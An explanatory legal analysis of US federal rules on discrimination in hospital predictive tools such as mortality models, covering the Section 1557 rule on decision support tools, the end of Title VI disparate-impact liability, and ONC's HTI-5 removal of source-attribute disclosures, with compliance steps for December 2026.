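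The rule clearly covers a model that selects patients for palliative care, but it may not cover one that only compares hospitals' death rates. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, excludes tools for billing, staffing and other administration when they are unrelated to clinical decisions about patients.

When the office judges whether a hospital made a reasonable effort, it may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. The office expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. A hospital doesn't have to obtain the training data, but if it has reason to believe that a tool uses a protected attribute, it should check public sources or ask the developer.

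The HHS Office for Civil Rights also lets hospitals choose how to mitigate the risk. Its 2025 letter to health care organizations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, suggests written policies, staff training, human review, and audits of how tools perform in practice. Its main example is the kidney function equation. A hospital can switch to the version without race. If it keeps the old version, it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients marked as Black don't get fewer referrals or transplant listings than they would if marked as not Black.

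Some commenters wanted hospitals to tell patients which tools they use. Others wanted to protect hospitals from liability when they use a tool as its developer intended. The office adopted neither proposal. It calls disclosure to patients a best practice and holds each hospital responsible for its own compliance, regardless of the developer's liability.

### Whether the rule reaches zip code and payer

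The office says Section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination, so a hospital can't avoid the ban by replacing race with a variable that stands in for it. But hospitals don't have to identify every tool that measures a protected attribute indirectly, because there are too many possible indirect measures. The office says they should "exercise caution" with tools known to use such measures.

| Input | Does it trigger the duty to identify the tool? | Main legal concern |
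|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Openly different treatment |
| Age | Yes | Usually small, if age has a clinical purpose |
| Zip code | Not by itself | Use as a stand-in for race or national origin |
| Payer | Not by itself | Use as a stand-in for race, age or disability |

The duty applies to almost all mortality models because they use age. The rule requires the hospital to mitigate the risk of discrimination "resulting from the tool's use". That wording isn't limited to the input that triggered the duty, so it can be read to cover the whole model, including its use of zip codes. A hospital could argue for a narrower reading, since the office says that mitigation may vary with the input and that age may require little of it. The office has published no example that settles the question for zip code.

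One test suggested in the 2025 letter checks whether a tool's output varies with the tool's own measurements of race or another protected attribute. Like the descriptor-swap test, it can't reveal a racial gap in a model that has no race field.

When insurers raised concerns about their outreach programs, the office wrote that the rule lets programs use social determinants of health to find people who need more support, as long as they don't discriminate on a protected basis. A hospital that offers extra home visits in zip codes with poor access to care is therefore less likely to violate the rule than one that uses the same zip codes to ration beds.

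### The rule's status after the June 2026 notice

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule on October 22, 2025, but only insofar as they extend the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest of the rule remains in force, including 92.210, which covers decision support tools. HHS's June 2026 notice of the decision lists the affected provisions, and 92.210 is not among them (Federal Register, 2026).

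### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations used to prohibit not only intentional discrimination but also criteria and methods of running a program that had an unintended discriminatory effect.

Only the government could act on a complaint under that part of the regulations. Patients couldn't sue, because the Supreme Court ruled out private lawsuits over disparate impact under Title VI in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people.

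On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a rule that ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. The rule took effect immediately, without prior public comment. LeadingAge reports that it also removed two provisions. One required organizations that had discriminated in the past to take affirmative action to overcome the effects. The other let them give special consideration to race to reach groups their programs didn't adequately serve.

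HHS's main reason is that Congress banned only intentional discrimination, so the regulations went further than the law. A similar Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2026) quotes *Sandoval*, where the Court called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. This is a strong argument about what the statute bans, but it doesn't settle whether agencies could go further by regulation. The Court in *Sandoval* assumed they could but didn't decide the point.

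HHS also argues that the old regulations encouraged organizations to balance their numbers by race to avoid trouble with regulators. A hospital could do this with a mortality model by setting a different threshold for each racial group to close the gap, but it would then be treating patients differently because of race. A hospital can also narrow a gap without basing any decision on race by measuring patients better, as happened with the model that used delayed care.

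The Justice Department adopted a similar rule in December 2025. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that the rule will make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify, prevent and remedy. It also objects that the public had no chance to comment. The first objection applies especially to zip codes in predictive models, because developers can create a large racial gap without intending to or knowing about it.

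HHS will still investigate intentional discrimination, and it will consider statistical disparities along with other evidence of intent. The gap of 88% to 25% in the bed example would probably not be enough to show intent by itself. It would be stronger evidence if the hospital had known about the gap and could give no medical reason for rejecting a more accurate model with a smaller gap.

HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, so the Section 1557 duties to identify tools and mitigate risk remain. But Section 1557 defines racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so it is less clear whether an unintended racial gap still violates the general ban in 92.210. HHS seems unlikely to pursue such a case now.

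The change doesn't affect protections against age and disability discrimination, because Title VI doesn't cover either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Office for Civil Rights investigated state guidelines for rationing hospital care, and six states revised theirs. In Utah, the complaint concerned age and disability. A hospital that uses predicted death to ration beds still has to take such complaints seriously, including when payer is a proxy for disability.

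### The 31 source attributes and their removal

A hospital can't assess a model's inputs if it doesn't know what they are. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies medical record software, addressed this problem in a January 2024 rule, which calls such models "decision support interventions" (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing health data.

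From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main topics as who built and funded the tool, whom it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

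Under some of the attributes, developers had to state whether a tool used race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth or data on social determinants of health as inputs, and how well the training data represented the groups concerned. Others covered how developers tried to make the tool fair and how they measured its fairness. No attribute specifically named zip code or payer, so a hospital might still have had to ask about those.

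The requirement was also narrower than the civil rights rule. It applied to tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software, so a hospital that built its own mortality model or bought one separately might have no such description.

ONC removed the source attributes and the risk management requirement in its HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026. The rule eliminates 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises another seven, with estimated savings of about $1.5 billion (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

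Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). That is Sunday, December 27, and Nonalgorithmic gives the effective date as Monday, December 28. Three amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. The disclosure requirement therefore still applies in early December 2026, but only for a few more weeks.

The case for removal is that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while caring for patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC expects removal to give developers more time for what hospitals need and to bring more companies into the market. It also says algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

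A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the descriptions. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. Those teams could ask for a tool's description before it went into use and later compare the tool's performance with what the vendor had promised. Many decision support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

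The nondiscrimination rule was designed partly around the disclosures. The Office for Civil Rights expected the two to "work in tandem", with hospitals using the source attributes to find out whether a tool measured race or another protected attribute. Hospitals must still identify such tools but will lose a standard way of doing so. Large hospitals can probably get the same information by contract. Small hospitals have less power to demand it, although the office takes size and resources into account.

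### What a hospital must do as of December 2026

Suppose a hospital uses a mortality model to choose patients for palliative care consultations. The inputs are age, sex, diagnoses, payer and a deprivation score for the patient's zip code, but not race. Because the model uses age and sex, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify it as a tool covered by 92.210 and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from its use. The hospital must keep doing so as its tools change.

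A hospital may keep zip code and payer in the model unless it uses either to treat patients differently because of race, disability or another protected attribute. The hospital would be wise to write down its medical reason for including each, since HHS would look at those reasons if someone alleged intentional discrimination. If the model also used race, the hospital would need a much stronger justification, because the Office for Civil Rights considers race a "highly suspect" input.

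No federal rule requires this hospital to equalize the model's error rates, tell patients about the model or fully audit it by race. An audit would be good evidence of reasonable efforts, but if it found a large gap and the hospital did nothing, the results could help someone argue that the hospital intended the gap.

If the model came with certified software, the hospital should save a copy of the source attributes before December 28. For later purchases and updates, it will need to put the same information into its contracts and ask specifically about zip code and payer. It should also check state law, because Section 1557 doesn't override state or local rules that give patients more protection.
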